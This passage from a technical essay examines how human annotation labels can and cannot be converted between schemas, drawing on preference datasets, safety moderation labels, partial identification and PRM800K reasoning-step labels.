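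*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared five open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, and found that some recorded only which reply in each pair was preferred. When a reward model scored the replies, its scores matched the recorded order for only 70–80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. The reward model is presumably wrong about some of the rest. But where only the order survives, the record doesn't show whether a mismatch came from a near tie, a labelling mistake or an error by the reward model.

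The date of each label matters most when the instructions changed partway through, as Anthropic's did. A dataset's release date can't replace the dates of its labels, and even release dates can be uncertain. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) dated releases for a history of training datasets by taking the earlier of the upload time and the date of the accompanying paper.

### Labels that pass through several datasets

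Li and colleagues started with 83 popular datasets for the later stages of language-model training. They had AI agents read each dataset's download page, papers and blog posts, note which older datasets it drew on, and then do the same for those. Experts checked the links the agents were unsure about. The search identified 430 datasets and 971 links between them. One dataset included the same source more than once, and 46% of its entries were redundant.

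This method depends on dataset makers naming their sources somewhere. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, instead compared the text of the items, which can reveal undocumented links. They studied datasets of questions with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, and traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million items to 20 original sources. They call many of these datasets "openly-closed", because anyone can download them but their origins are unclear. One dataset had turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and many later datasets inherited the converted questions. A mistake in a conversion rule could spread in the same way.

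These two audits show how widely data spreads but little about human judgments, because we can know which source an item came from without knowing what question the annotators there answered.

Onuoha and colleagues' audit includes a Swahili hate-speech dataset made by relabelling posts from three older collections: a sentiment dataset, a set of election misinformation and an earlier hate-speech dataset. Another team merged material from the same three collections into a dataset of 101,014 items on political hate speech. Largely the same tweets now appear under several names, with different categories each time. Adding up the datasets' sizes therefore counts the same tweets repeatedly, and a model's results on two of the datasets are not independent.

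The overlapping tweets, which have human labels under several schemas, could also serve as an almost ready-made bridge sample if someone can match them across the files. But the annotators differed as well as the schemas, so a changed label would not show whether the schema or the annotator was responsible.

Sometimes a later dataset keeps the label but changes the reply. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses a dataset called HH-Golden, which takes prompts from HH-RLHF and replaces the preferred replies with newly generated, higher-quality ones. Suppose a red-team worker marked reply A as more harmful than reply B. Anthropic stored B as "chosen", and a later team replaced B with reply C. C may well be better than A, but no worker compared them, so converting this pair to "a human judged C less harmful" would create a false record.

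Publishing good records doesn't guarantee that later users will take them into account. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Anthropic's work on HH-RLHF, fewer than half of which were about safety. Anthropic had mentioned a possible conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of its data, but half of the papers treated the conflict as a general trade-off in making models safe.

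### Why the records are thin

Some records stay private for legal or commercial reasons. Chang and colleagues cite legal concerns, privacy concerns and simple refusal to publish, and say instructions for labelling medical images are often proprietary. Djuhera and colleagues say AI companies often keep their preference data private because of licensing restrictions or intellectual property concerns. A later team that licenses only the labels may never see the instructions.

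Academic researchers have different reasons. Geiger and colleagues suggest that authors, especially junior ones, may hold on to a dataset until they have published as many papers from it as they can. Preparing data for others also takes time and skill, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the project. Instructions are especially hard to preserve because they keep changing, and somebody has to save each version while the team is busy labelling.

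A record can be missing because researchers wanted to protect annotators. Onuoha and colleagues describe at least one case in which researchers limited repeat labelling so that fewer people had to read abusive material. This leaves no way to measure agreement, and the problem is worst in languages with few available annotators. Writing to the original team may turn up old instructions or dates, but in a case like this no further votes exist.

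## Why a coarse label cannot settle a finer one

A team may be unable to convert the old labels even with the complete record, including the instructions, every vote and all the dates, because the new label can depend on something the original annotators were not asked about. A little notation shows which conversions have this problem.

Converting an old label requires P(y | z, x), the probability of each new label y given the old label z and the item x. For the dog reply, x is the exchange with the chatbot, z is "unsafe", and y might be "animal cruelty".

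In a merge, y is a function of z, so one new label has probability 1 whatever the item is. In a split, several new labels remain possible. If the new schema does nothing except subdivide the old categories, then for every new label that falls under z,

P(y | z, x) = P(y | x) / P(z | x)

The denominator of this fraction is the total probability of all the new labels under z, which a model can learn from the old data. The numerator is the probability of one particular new label, which a model can't learn from the old data because nobody recorded the new labels. Suppose moderators press "unsafe" for 60% of replies like x. Perhaps 50% are hate and 10% are violent, or the other way round. Both splits predict the same old labels, but the chance that an "unsafe" reply is hate is 83% in the first and 17% in the second. Another million old labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but would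 not help tell the two splits apart.

In *Learning from Indirect Observations*, Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019) state a general condition that a model can learn fine labels from indirect ones only if different probabilities for the fine labels always lead to different probabilities for what the annotators recorded. Coarse labels alone do not meet this condition. The researchers also ran a test on small pictures in ten classes, which they pooled into four groups, such as "large vehicle" for aeroplanes and ships. A model trained on 60,000 group labels named the right class 38.7% of the time, while someone who always knew the group and guessed within it would score 40%.

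A modest amount of new labelling clearly helps. Adding 10,000 fine labels raised the model's accuracy to 90.1%, close to the 93.1% it reached with 60,000. The comparison doesn't show how accurate the model would have been with only the 10,000 fine labels.

Omitting a category from a schema loses no information when only one category could fill the gap. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* analyses recordings of caged mice that annotators had labelled under four schemas, drawn from a list of 13 behaviours. One schema lacked a single behaviour, so if every annotator left a moment blank, the mouse was presumably doing that. This schema and the full list both scored 1.48 on the paper's measure of information about the true behaviour, while a schema with more gaps scored 0.87.

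### Counting without guessing

Suppose moderators read 1,000 replies and marked 300 unsafe, and a later team wants to know how many were hateful. If the new schema only subdivides "unsafe", the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 300.

Economists call this partial identification, meaning the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts it with sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If 30,000 of 100,000 replies were marked unsafe, the share of all replies containing hate could still be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

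Even such a wide range shows how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions, and sometimes it is enough for a decision. For example, a team that needs 500 examples of hate to train a classifier already knows that this dataset can't supply them. Such a range can still look useless. Manski mentions that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers, later dismissed its results as too large to be useful.

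Real records can narrow the range. If moderators' notes identify 40 of the 300 replies as hate and 110 as something else, between 40 and 190 are hate. A default rule that assigns every reply without a note to "violence" would put the count at exactly 40, but the extra precision comes entirely from the rule. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, a principle Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

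### Why rare categories grow

A team will usually want one number, so it may have a model sort the 300 unsafe replies. Suppose the model catches 70% of the hate cases and wrongly tags 10% of the other replies as hate. If n replies are really hate, it reports

0.7 × n + 0.1 × (300 − n)

| True hate cases | Correctly tagged | Wrongly tagged | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 84 | 18 | 102 |
| 75 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 75 |
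| 30 | 21 | 27 | 48 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The same model undercounts hate when it is common and overcounts it when it is rare. When a category is rare, most replies fall outside it, so even a low error rate produces many false tags. The model tags 30 replies as hate when there are no true cases, and when there are 30, more than half of its tags are wrong. A new, finer schema with a dozen categories makes this problem worse because several of them will be rare.

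*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to estimate how often Pinterest users see content that breaks a policy. If one view in 1,000 is a violation and the labelling model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of its detections are false. The researchers found that these false detections are rarely innocent material and usually fall close to the policy line. An inflated count may therefore still track violating and borderline content together, but it doesn't measure the category as the policy defines it.

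A correct total doesn't show that the individual labels are right. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small language models check 500 tweets for hate speech, of which 43.0% were hateful according to the reference labels. Two models flagged 75.2% and 70.6% of the tweets. The third flagged exactly 43.0%, but only because the 31.6% of hateful tweets it missed were offset by the 23.9% of other tweets it wrongly flagged. With the same error rates, it would flag about 28% of a collection in which 10% of tweets were hateful. Current models make fewer mistakes, but their errors combine in the same way.

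A team that knows both error rates can calculate the true count, but it can learn those rates only from items that people have labelled under the new schema.

### When the schemas cut across each other

In these examples every new category sat inside an old one. Now suppose the two teams draw the line between safe and unsafe differently, so that some old "safe" replies are violations and some old "unsafe" ones are fine. The old label is then only evidence about the new one, and the formula has an extra term:

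P(y | z, x) = P(z | y, x) × P(y | x) / P(z | x)

The new term, P(z | y, x), is the probability that the old moderators would have given this item the label z if its correct new label is y. When one schema subdivides the other, this probability is always 1 or 0, and the definitions determine which. When their categories only partly overlap, it depends on how the moderators behaved. The old labels alone then no longer limit the number of violations among the 1,000 replies to 300 or any other number.

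Totals from a separate sample can limit how many old labels could be wrong under the new definition. Suppose the team labels a large random sample from the same source under the new schema and finds that 40% are violations, or about 400 in every 1,000. If all 300 old "unsafe" replies are violations, another 100 must be among the 700 "safe" ones. If none are, all 400 must be. So between 14% and 57% of the old "safe" labels are wrong under the new definition. This way of calculating limits on an overlap from two separate totals goes back, according to Manski, to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1951 and, less formally, to George Boole a century earlier.

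Even exact conversion rates may be of little help in inferring the labels of individual items. Zhang and colleagues tested this with census data. They hid people's marital status, gave a model the share of each group with each status, and had it predict individuals' status from details such as age and working hours. With groups based on family relationship, the model was right 67.9% of the time, close to its 70.7% accuracy when trained on actual marital status. With groups based on education, it was right only 49.1% of the time.

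Education is a weaker predictor of marital status than family relationship is. The method also assumes that a person's group depends only on marital status. This is false for education, because schooling also depends on age. Moderation labels can break the same assumption. If moderators were more likely to mark a reply "unsafe" when it contained swearing, two replies with the same new label could have had different chances of getting the old one.

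### What one choice rules out

Preference pairs have the same problem. Suppose a new schema compares replies A and B on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A can be better, equal or worse on each attribute, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible patterns. The old label records only that somebody chose A.

If people prefer a reply only when it is better on at least one of the three, then choosing A rules out every pattern in which A is equal or worse on all three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these, so 19 remain. If the annotator could not record a tie, A and B may have been equal on all three, so 20 remain.

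Ties are common when annotators can record them. For the MultiPref preference dataset, annotators answered questions about these same three attributes and their overall preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of MultiPref's annotations are ties after the longest texts are removed. A forced choice would have turned all of these ties into preferences.

Converting "chosen" into "more harmless" would be wrong for 10 of the 19 patterns, because A is more harmless in 9, equally harmless in 5 and less harmless in 5. The error rate may differ from 10 in 19 because some patterns are much more common than others, and how common each one is can't be determined from the old choices.

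Going from three attributes to one overall verdict leaves fewer labels, but it is a merge only if the attributes determine the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies a strict Pareto rule to MultiPref, under which a reply wins if it is no worse on any attribute and better on at least one. This rule settles 14 of the 27 possible patterns of answers, 7 in favour of each reply. In 12 others the attributes conflict, and in the last one the replies are equal on all three. Whether a more helpful but less truthful reply wins depends on how much the person cares about each attribute, which the three answers don't include.

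Training a reward model on the old choices doesn't recover the attributes either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that different reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. If response A scores one point higher than response B, the difference could come entirely from helpfulness, or A could be two points more truthful and one point more harmful.

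### What makes a split possible

In partial-label learning, a more hopeful version of the problem, each item comes with several candidate labels, exactly one of which is correct. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) applies this approach to naming faces in the television series *Lost*. A screenplay lists the characters in a scene but does not match the names to faces. If one scene lists Jack and Kate and another lists Jack and Sawyer, a face that appears in both is probably Jack's. On 16 episodes, with eight possible names, the method was wrong 6% of the time.

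This works because each character appears with different people in different scenes. If two characters always appeared together, it would be impossible to tell which was which. Cour and colleagues measure this problem with an "ambiguity degree", the highest probability that a particular wrong label accompanies the right one. It ranges from 0, when every label is unambiguous, to 1, when some wrong label always accompanies the right one. The old label "unsafe" has an ambiguity degree of 1 because it stands for the same list of candidates every time.

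A second old dataset with a different schema can supply the missing variety. In Zhang and colleagues' picture experiment, the model reached 88.4% without any fine labels when they added labels that each ruled out one class, such as "not a cat". Similarly, one team's "unsafe" labels might become more useful when combined with another team's "hateful or not" labels, provided both teams used compatible definitions on similar material.

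*Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) states how much variety in the labels is enough. Its example is a dog expert who names breeds of dog but writes only "cat" for cats, and a cat expert who does the reverse. If each labels half the pictures at random, half of the labels are fine ones. More generally, if at least a fraction α of the difference between any two distributions of fine labels remains in the coarse labels, a model can learn from coarse labels almost anything it can learn from fine ones. The number of labels the guarantee requires grows with 1/α², so halving α quadruples it. The value of α is 1/2 for the two experts and 0 for a dataset that contains only the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

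The experts' example depends on pictures being chosen at random to get fine labels. Statisticians call a weaker version of this condition "coarsened at random", and it fails easily when a team merges datasets. For example, suppose a merged dataset has 200 unsafe replies, 100 of them hate and 100 about self-harm. Annotators labeled half of the hate cases "hate", but they never had "self-harm" as an option. The data therefore contain 50 "hate" labels and 150 plain "unsafe" ones. The same data would result from 200 hate cases of which a quarter got the specific label, or from 50 hate cases that all got it, so the number of hate cases could be anything from 50 to 200.

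Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, show that a classifier trained in the standard way in this situation assigns images of the never-named class to one of the named classes beside it. In tests on pictures of cars, birds and aircraft, they removed all the specific labels for one class in each group and 90% of those for the others. Seven existing kinds of classifier correctly stopped at the broad category for at most 17% of the images from the never-named class. Mohammad and Younis's own method did so for 76–85%, but it assumes that the classes within a group are equally common, which in the example above would give 100 and 100. That assumption is reasonable for a curated collection of bird pictures but much less so for types of harm.

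Manski argues that "missing at random", the equivalent assumption for missing data, is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Annotators probably use the coarse label when a case is hard, so the finely labelled cases will be the easy ones. But a later team can make the assumption true by choosing at random which old items people will relabel.

### What a confident model adds

A language model can read the item, so it can supply evidence about P(y | x), the part of the formula that the old labels lack. If the new label is a plain fact about the reply, such as whether it names a drug, a good model may be able to determine it from the item, and the old "unsafe" label then adds little.

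The annotator's reason is different. Suppose a reply contains an ethnic slur and instructions for picking a lock. One moderator presses "unsafe" because of the slur and another because of the lock. Both leave the same record, the same x and the same z, so a model that reads the record gives the same output for both. If it returns "hate, 97%", that can be an excellent description of the reply and still be wrong about the second moderator. In symbols, with m for the model's output,

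P(reason | z, x, m) = P(reason | z, x)

because the model works out m from z and x. The model may be much better than the team at judging what x implies, including how people usually react to such replies. But a score of 97% for "hate" normally measures how well the reply fits the definition of hate, and it would be just as high if every moderator had been thinking about the lock.

To find out which moderator had which reason, a team needs evidence from outside that one record. If the files link each person's votes, the team might discover that one moderator passed twenty other replies containing slurs and marked every lock-picking guide unsafe.

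## Conversion rules for labels on reasoning steps

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels on steps of mathematics solutions. Researchers use it to train process reward models. Its files link each label to the person who gave it, and OpenAI also published the annotation instructions and a time stamp for every labelled solution, so a later team can check most of what it needs to know. Even so, researchers have converted the labels in several incompatible ways, which differ in how they treat steps marked "neutral" and steps that come after a mistake.

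For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a model based on GPT-4 to write solutions to competition-style problems, and annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The annotators could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. In a short first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, they rated several candidate versions of each step. In the second phase, they read one finished solution and stopped at the first negative step. For this phase, the researchers mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly.

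### What "neutral" means

The paper describes the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, neutral "indicates ambiguity", for example because a step is subtly misleading, or is a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The appendix on instructions defines a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step as one that also makes progress, and every other step as negative. A neutral label therefore means that the annotator judged the step correct under the second description, but left its correctness open under the first.

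| New question about a neutral step | If neutral means "ambiguous" | If neutral means "correct, but no progress" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | Unknown, so drop the label or pick a side | Yes |
| Does the step advance the solution? | Unknown | No |

The full instructions for the second phase mostly support the appendix. They name the labels Great, Okay and Bad, and reserve Okay for steps that are correct and appropriate but redundant or stalling, such as repeating the problem or remarking that it is hard. OpenAI's guide to the files similarly explains a sample rating of 0, the code for neutral, by saying that the step isn't incorrect but makes no progress.

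In one example from the main text of the instructions, a solution to x² + x = 0 divides by x on the assumption that x is not 0. The suggested label is "good", or maybe "okay" because the step leaves some confusion about what happens when x is 0. The instructions also leave borderline cases to the annotator's judgment. Writing out the definition of n! could be Great, because remembering it is a first step, or Okay, because everyone knows it. If a solution lists the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the early entries are Great, but somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ they become Okay, because by then the solution should have pointed out the pattern.

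Converting a neutral label to "correct" is fairly safe, but converting it to "useless" is riskier because the same sentence can be labeled positive in one solution and neutral in another.

Converting the negative label to "mathematically false" will mislabel some true steps. Under the instructions, annotators rate a true statement Bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it, or if it leads straight into an obvious dead end.

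### A small difference in scores

Lightman and colleagues tested whether the treatment of neutral labels matters. Their reward model gives a probability for each of the three labels at every step. To get a single score per step, they counted neutral as either positive or negative. They scored each solution by multiplying its step scores or taking the lowest one. For each of 500 test problems, they took the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions and checked its final answer.

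| | Multiply the step scores | Take the lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% correct | 77.6% correct |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% correct | 77.8% correct |

When a solution's score was the product of its step scores, counting neutral labels as positive led to four more correct answers out of 500 problems than counting them as negative. When the score was the lowest step score, it led to one fewer. Even if only four problems accounted for the larger difference, all changing in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. Either rule is therefore adequate for choosing among many solutions by the same model.

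Part of the reason may be that ranking depends only on comparisons. Suppose a solution opens by restating the problem, and the reward model gives that step an 88% probability of being neutral, 10% positive and 2% negative. The step scores 0.98 if neutral counts as positive and 0.10 if it counts as negative. But if every candidate opens in the same way, the step multiplies all their scores by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

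The reward model learned all three labels, and the researchers merged neutral with positive only when scoring, so the test does not show that the two are interchangeable. A team that merges them before training permanently loses the distinction.

Checking final answers is also a weak test of step labels. In *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read 500 solutions to similar problems, all with the right final answer, and found a mistake in 94 of them. A conversion rule could make a reward model worse at noticing such mistakes without changing the percentages in the table.

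Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter baseline model on PRM800K after merging the labels. They counted neutral labels as positive, which fits the instructions and suits a test concerned only with errors. Their test, ProcessBench, measures how well models find the first mistake in a solution. The baseline's F1 score was 56.5, while the best of five other open process reward models scored 42.1. F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. The other models had different training data, so the result is good evidence for the value of PRM800K's human labels but little evidence for or against counting neutral labels as positive.

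### After the first mistake

Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first negative step to allow a simple comparison with reward models that learn only whether a whole solution is right, and to keep the labelling cost similar. Zheng and colleagues add that it is often unclear what "correct" means after a mistake. If a step finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the later algebra may be flawless and still use the wrong number.

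An earlier team at DeepMind did label the steps after the first mistake. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution to a grade-school math problem. A step was a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. The researchers then labelled every step before the first major mistake correct, and that step and every later one incorrect.

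This turned judgments on 1,560 solutions into 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution. The judgments were reliable, with pairs of annotators agreeing on the first incorrect step 92% of the time after the researchers removed the least consistent annotators. But the labels after the mistake add no human evidence, so 9,856 overstates how much people contributed. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes a similar shortcut built into annotation software. In the default mode, the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the tool marks all the earlier ones correct.

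Uesato and colleagues' rule is sound for the meaning they gave the label, which is that the steps so far are correct. Write e₁ = 1 if step 1 is correct on its own and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other steps. Their label for step i is then

c_i = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_i

Once one factor is 0, every later product is 0. A team can therefore convert PRM800K's second phase to this meaning without reading the rest of the solution, as long as it accepts the original definition of a negative step. The team cannot recover e_i for the later steps from the existing labels.

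The sample solution in OpenAI's guide illustrates the difference. It takes 16 steps to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The third step factorises 200,000 wrongly, and the annotator's ratings end there. The next ten steps work out the prime factors of 20!, and they are all true and don't use the faulty factorisation. Labelling them "incorrect" is right if each label covers the whole solution up to that step, but it would teach ten false labels to a reward model that is supposed to judge each step separately.

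An unlabelled step also doesn't always follow a mistake. The files record why each annotator stopped, and one possible reason is giving up. In first-phase records, the solution continued from one of the acceptable candidates, so a step listed after a negative one may not build on it.

### One solution under several rules

Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of 3⁵⁰ + 2. Dividing 50 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so 3⁵⁰ ends in 9 and the answer is 1. A model writes a six-step solution and gets the wrong answer.

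| Step | Second-phase record | Neutral as positive | Neutral as negative | "Steps so far are correct" | Each step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We want the last digit of 3⁵⁰ + 2. | Neutral | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| 2. The last digits of powers of 3 repeat: 3, 9, 7, 1. | Positive | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Dividing 50 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3. | Negative | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
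| 4. So 3⁵⁰ ends in 7. | Blank | Blank | Blank | Incorrect | Debatable |
| 5. Adding 2 to a number ending in 7 gives a number ending in 9. | Blank | Blank | Blank | Incorrect | Correct |
| 6. The answer is 9. | Blank | Blank | Blank | Incorrect | Debatable |

Of the annotator's three labels, one becomes "incorrect" if neutral counts as positive, and two do if it counts as negative. Uesato and colleagues' rule makes four of the six steps "incorrect". Each rule seems reasonable, but a team that counted neutral as negative and then applied Uesato and colleagues' rule would reject the whole solution because it opens by restating the problem. All six steps would be "incorrect", including step 2, which the annotator had marked positive.

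Dropping the steps after the first mistake avoids inventing labels for them. Lightman and colleagues did this again when they used their large reward model to label solutions for training smaller reward models. They treated a step as incorrect if the large model gave the negative label a probability above 20%, and they dropped every step after the first incorrect one.

Dropping later steps leaves the wrong step last in every flawed solution, which makes these solutions useless for testing whether a model can find the mistake. When Zheng and colleagues compared ProcessBench with older tests, they counted only 90 usable solutions in PRM800K's test data, all from the first phase.

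### Adding error types by making new errors

A negative label in PRM800K doesn't record what kind of mistake the annotator saw. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* to test nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and redundancy. They took solutions that PRM800K's annotators had judged completely correct and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of error, so they didn't have to sort the old negative labels by type. For the category that tests whether a model accepts several correct solutions to the same problem, they used new solutions without errors. The test has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels.

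This avoids having to split a label, because the old labels are only needed to establish that the starting solution was right, and the error type comes from the request to GPT-4o. The remaining risk is that GPT-4o may not have made the requested change. Five volunteers checked 10% of the solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. An error rate of up to 8% is tolerable for comparing models whose scores are far apart, but less so for models that differ by a point or two. The inserted mistakes may also differ from the ones a model makes when solving a problem.

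PRMBench also counts a redundant step as an error, while PRM800K's instructions give redundancy as a typical reason for marking a step neutral. A reward model trained to treat neutral steps as correct will therefore tend to accept redundant steps that PRMBench counts as errors. This mismatch can explain only part of the poor performance on redundancy, though. Across 14 open process reward models, including some trained on other data, Song and colleagues report an average of 50.5 on redundancy and 57.7 overall, on a scale where random guessing scores 50.

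The two datasets also treat steps after the first error differently. PRMBench's solutions average about 13 steps, with the first error around step 8, but only about two steps are labelled as errors. Uesato and colleagues' rule would mark roughly six. A model that follows that rule perfectly would therefore lose points on PRMBench for labelling steps as it was trained to.

### When a true step lacks a reason

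A newer project, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026), had to deal with both of these differences. It produced step labels with Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Claude models wrote proofs in which every sentence came with a matching line of Lean. If a line failed, the team labelled that step and every later step incorrect. A second model call then sorted the failures so that the team could discard those caused by the Lean code rather than the mathematics. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human annotation.

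The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K, which they first converted to their own format. The paper doesn't explain how they converted the neutral labels. The copy trained on LeanPRM did better on four of five tests, by 4 to 14 points. On PRMBench, one of those four, the researchers scored only the location of the first error, because the default score would have penalised every model for following the instruction to mark later steps incorrect.

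The exception was ProcessBench, where the LeanPRM copy scored 74.9 and the PRM800K copy scored 83.0. The same model with neither kind of training scored 74.3, so the new labels barely helped there.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of this gap comes from different labelling conventions, but they have not tested this directly. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Step 2 of the six-step solution states a true pattern without giving a reason. A ProcessBench expert would probably accept it and put the first error at step 3. LeanPRM would put the first error at step 2 if the matching line of Lean failed for lack of an argument. A model that had learned LeanPRM's convention would then get no credit on ProcessBench for that solution, despite correctly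 rejecting it.

Their evidence comes from a longer training run, in which they counted how often the model flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench's experts did. The count rose from 158 to 236 to 379 as training went on. The explanation predicts this rise, but the training data changed between the first and second counts, so longer training may not account for all of it.

Other explanations also fit. The paper notes that ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, which would favour the PRM800K copy under any convention. Some of the LeanPRM labels are also probably wrong by their own standard. When the researchers had another AI model review 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, it judged 13 to be both true and adequately justified. A model trained on such labels would flag sound steps too early because of ordinary error rather than a stricter convention. PRM800K's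 annotators also had instructions to mark down badly explained steps, yet the copy trained on their labels did well.

The researchers suggest auditing the early flags, which would take little work. Experts could read the 379 steps and separate those that are true but unjustified from those that need no further argument. If most are true but unjustified, the two datasets use different definitions of a mistake, and better training on the same labels would not close the gap.

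### A conversion that outlasts its purpose

PRM800K was still used as a point of comparison in November 2026, when *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared a new reward model with Zheng and colleagues' baseline. The new model learned from final answers, without human step labels. It scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, against 55.0 for the baseline, and 62.4 on PRMBench, against 59.1.

Bao and colleagues argue that a decisive step and a harmless restatement should not receive the same credit. PRM800K's annotators recorded much of that distinction by marking restatements neutral, but the baseline's conversion rule removed it. On PRMBench's redundancy category, where the distinction matters most, the baseline scored 48.6 and the new model 52.5. Training the baseline on all three labels would test more fairly what the human annotators contributed there. The change might make no difference on ProcessBench,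 where a correct step that makes no progress still counts as correct.

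## Reading verdicts, values and reasons into old answers

The conversion rules for PRM800K all turn one judgment about a reasoning step into another about the same step. Other conversions change the kind of question, as when a later team treats "this comment contains an obscenity" as "this comment breaks the rules", or treats a choice between two replies as evidence of the annotator's values or reasons. Inferring a violation from an obscenity gives different results from asking people for a verdict, even though the inference seems logical.

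### From facts to verdicts

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of deduction with four invented codes. Each code prohibits three features, and an item with any one of them breaks the code.

The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each code and had 20 crowdworkers label every item in each of two conditions. In one condition, workers reported whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then deduced a verdict from each worker's answers, counting the item as breaking the code if the worker reported any of the three features. In the other condition, workers read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment.

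| Setting | Prohibited features | Average gap between conditions | Extra violations under the if-then rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | Much bare skin; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | About 20 points | 15–20 points |
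| Forum comments | Negative remarks about traits such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | About 10 points | Under 8 points |

A point is one percentage point of the workers who labelled an item. The third column shows the size of the difference, regardless of direction. The last column is smaller because the direct verdicts were harsher for some items, although the if-then rule produced more violations on average in all four settings.

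Suppose 12 of 20 people call a dog large and nobody reports poor grooming or aggression. Under the if-then rule, 60% of the labels count as a violation. If only 8 of the 20 people who read the pet code call the dog unsuitable, the share is 40% and the majority verdict flips. A 20-point drop from 95% to 75% would not change the majority verdict.

When the researchers tested each item separately, the share with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The test can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the result for comments is no evidence that the verdict on any particular comment changed. For meals, the test probably missed many real differences, because with 20 people in each group, 12 against 8 is not a significant difference. Among meals where at least 20% of workers had disagreed with the rest about the deduced verdict, the share rose to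 63%.

The researchers picked items that arguably had at least one prohibited feature. A random sample of meals or comments would include more clear cases, and the average gap would probably be smaller, so a later team can't use these figures to correct its own labels.

### Why the direct verdicts were milder

One possible explanation is that workers who read the code knew more about the setting. The same outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but very little for a night out. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues added a third condition, in which workers answered the original feature questions with a short description of the setting, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The deduced verdicts still differed from the direct ones in all four settings. The description did not significantly change the deduced verdicts for meals and dogs. For comments,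 the share of items with a significant difference between deduced and direct verdicts rose from about 4% to 10% when workers saw the description.

The experiment makes missing context an unlikely explanation. But workers in this third condition still did not see the code or know that their answers would decide a violation, so people might still answer differently when a "yes" has consequences. The researchers favour this explanation. Wrongly calling a dog unsuitable could harm its owner, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes it, so people may give close cases the benefit of the doubt when judging suitability.

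The researchers also tested the wording and order of the questions on smaller samples. They found no significant difference when they asked whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it violated it, or when they asked for the verdict after the features instead of before.

Mistaken reports may explain part of the gap, because the if-then rule gives every worker three chances to produce a violation by mistake. If workers wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, the rule will wrongly classify about 14% of harmless items as violations (1 − 0.95³). Balagopalan and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because workers who read the code also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But those workers had usually just given a verdict, and marking a dog as large after approving it would have contradicted that verdict.

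The lower feature counts also mean that a team converting in the opposite direction will tend to undercount the three features if it takes "no violation" to mean that all of them were absent.

The difference carries over into trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against direct verdicts. Those trained on deduced verdicts were less accurate and wrongly flagged more acceptable items. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. These were small models, but a better model would still have this problem because it would learn the harsher labels more faithfully.

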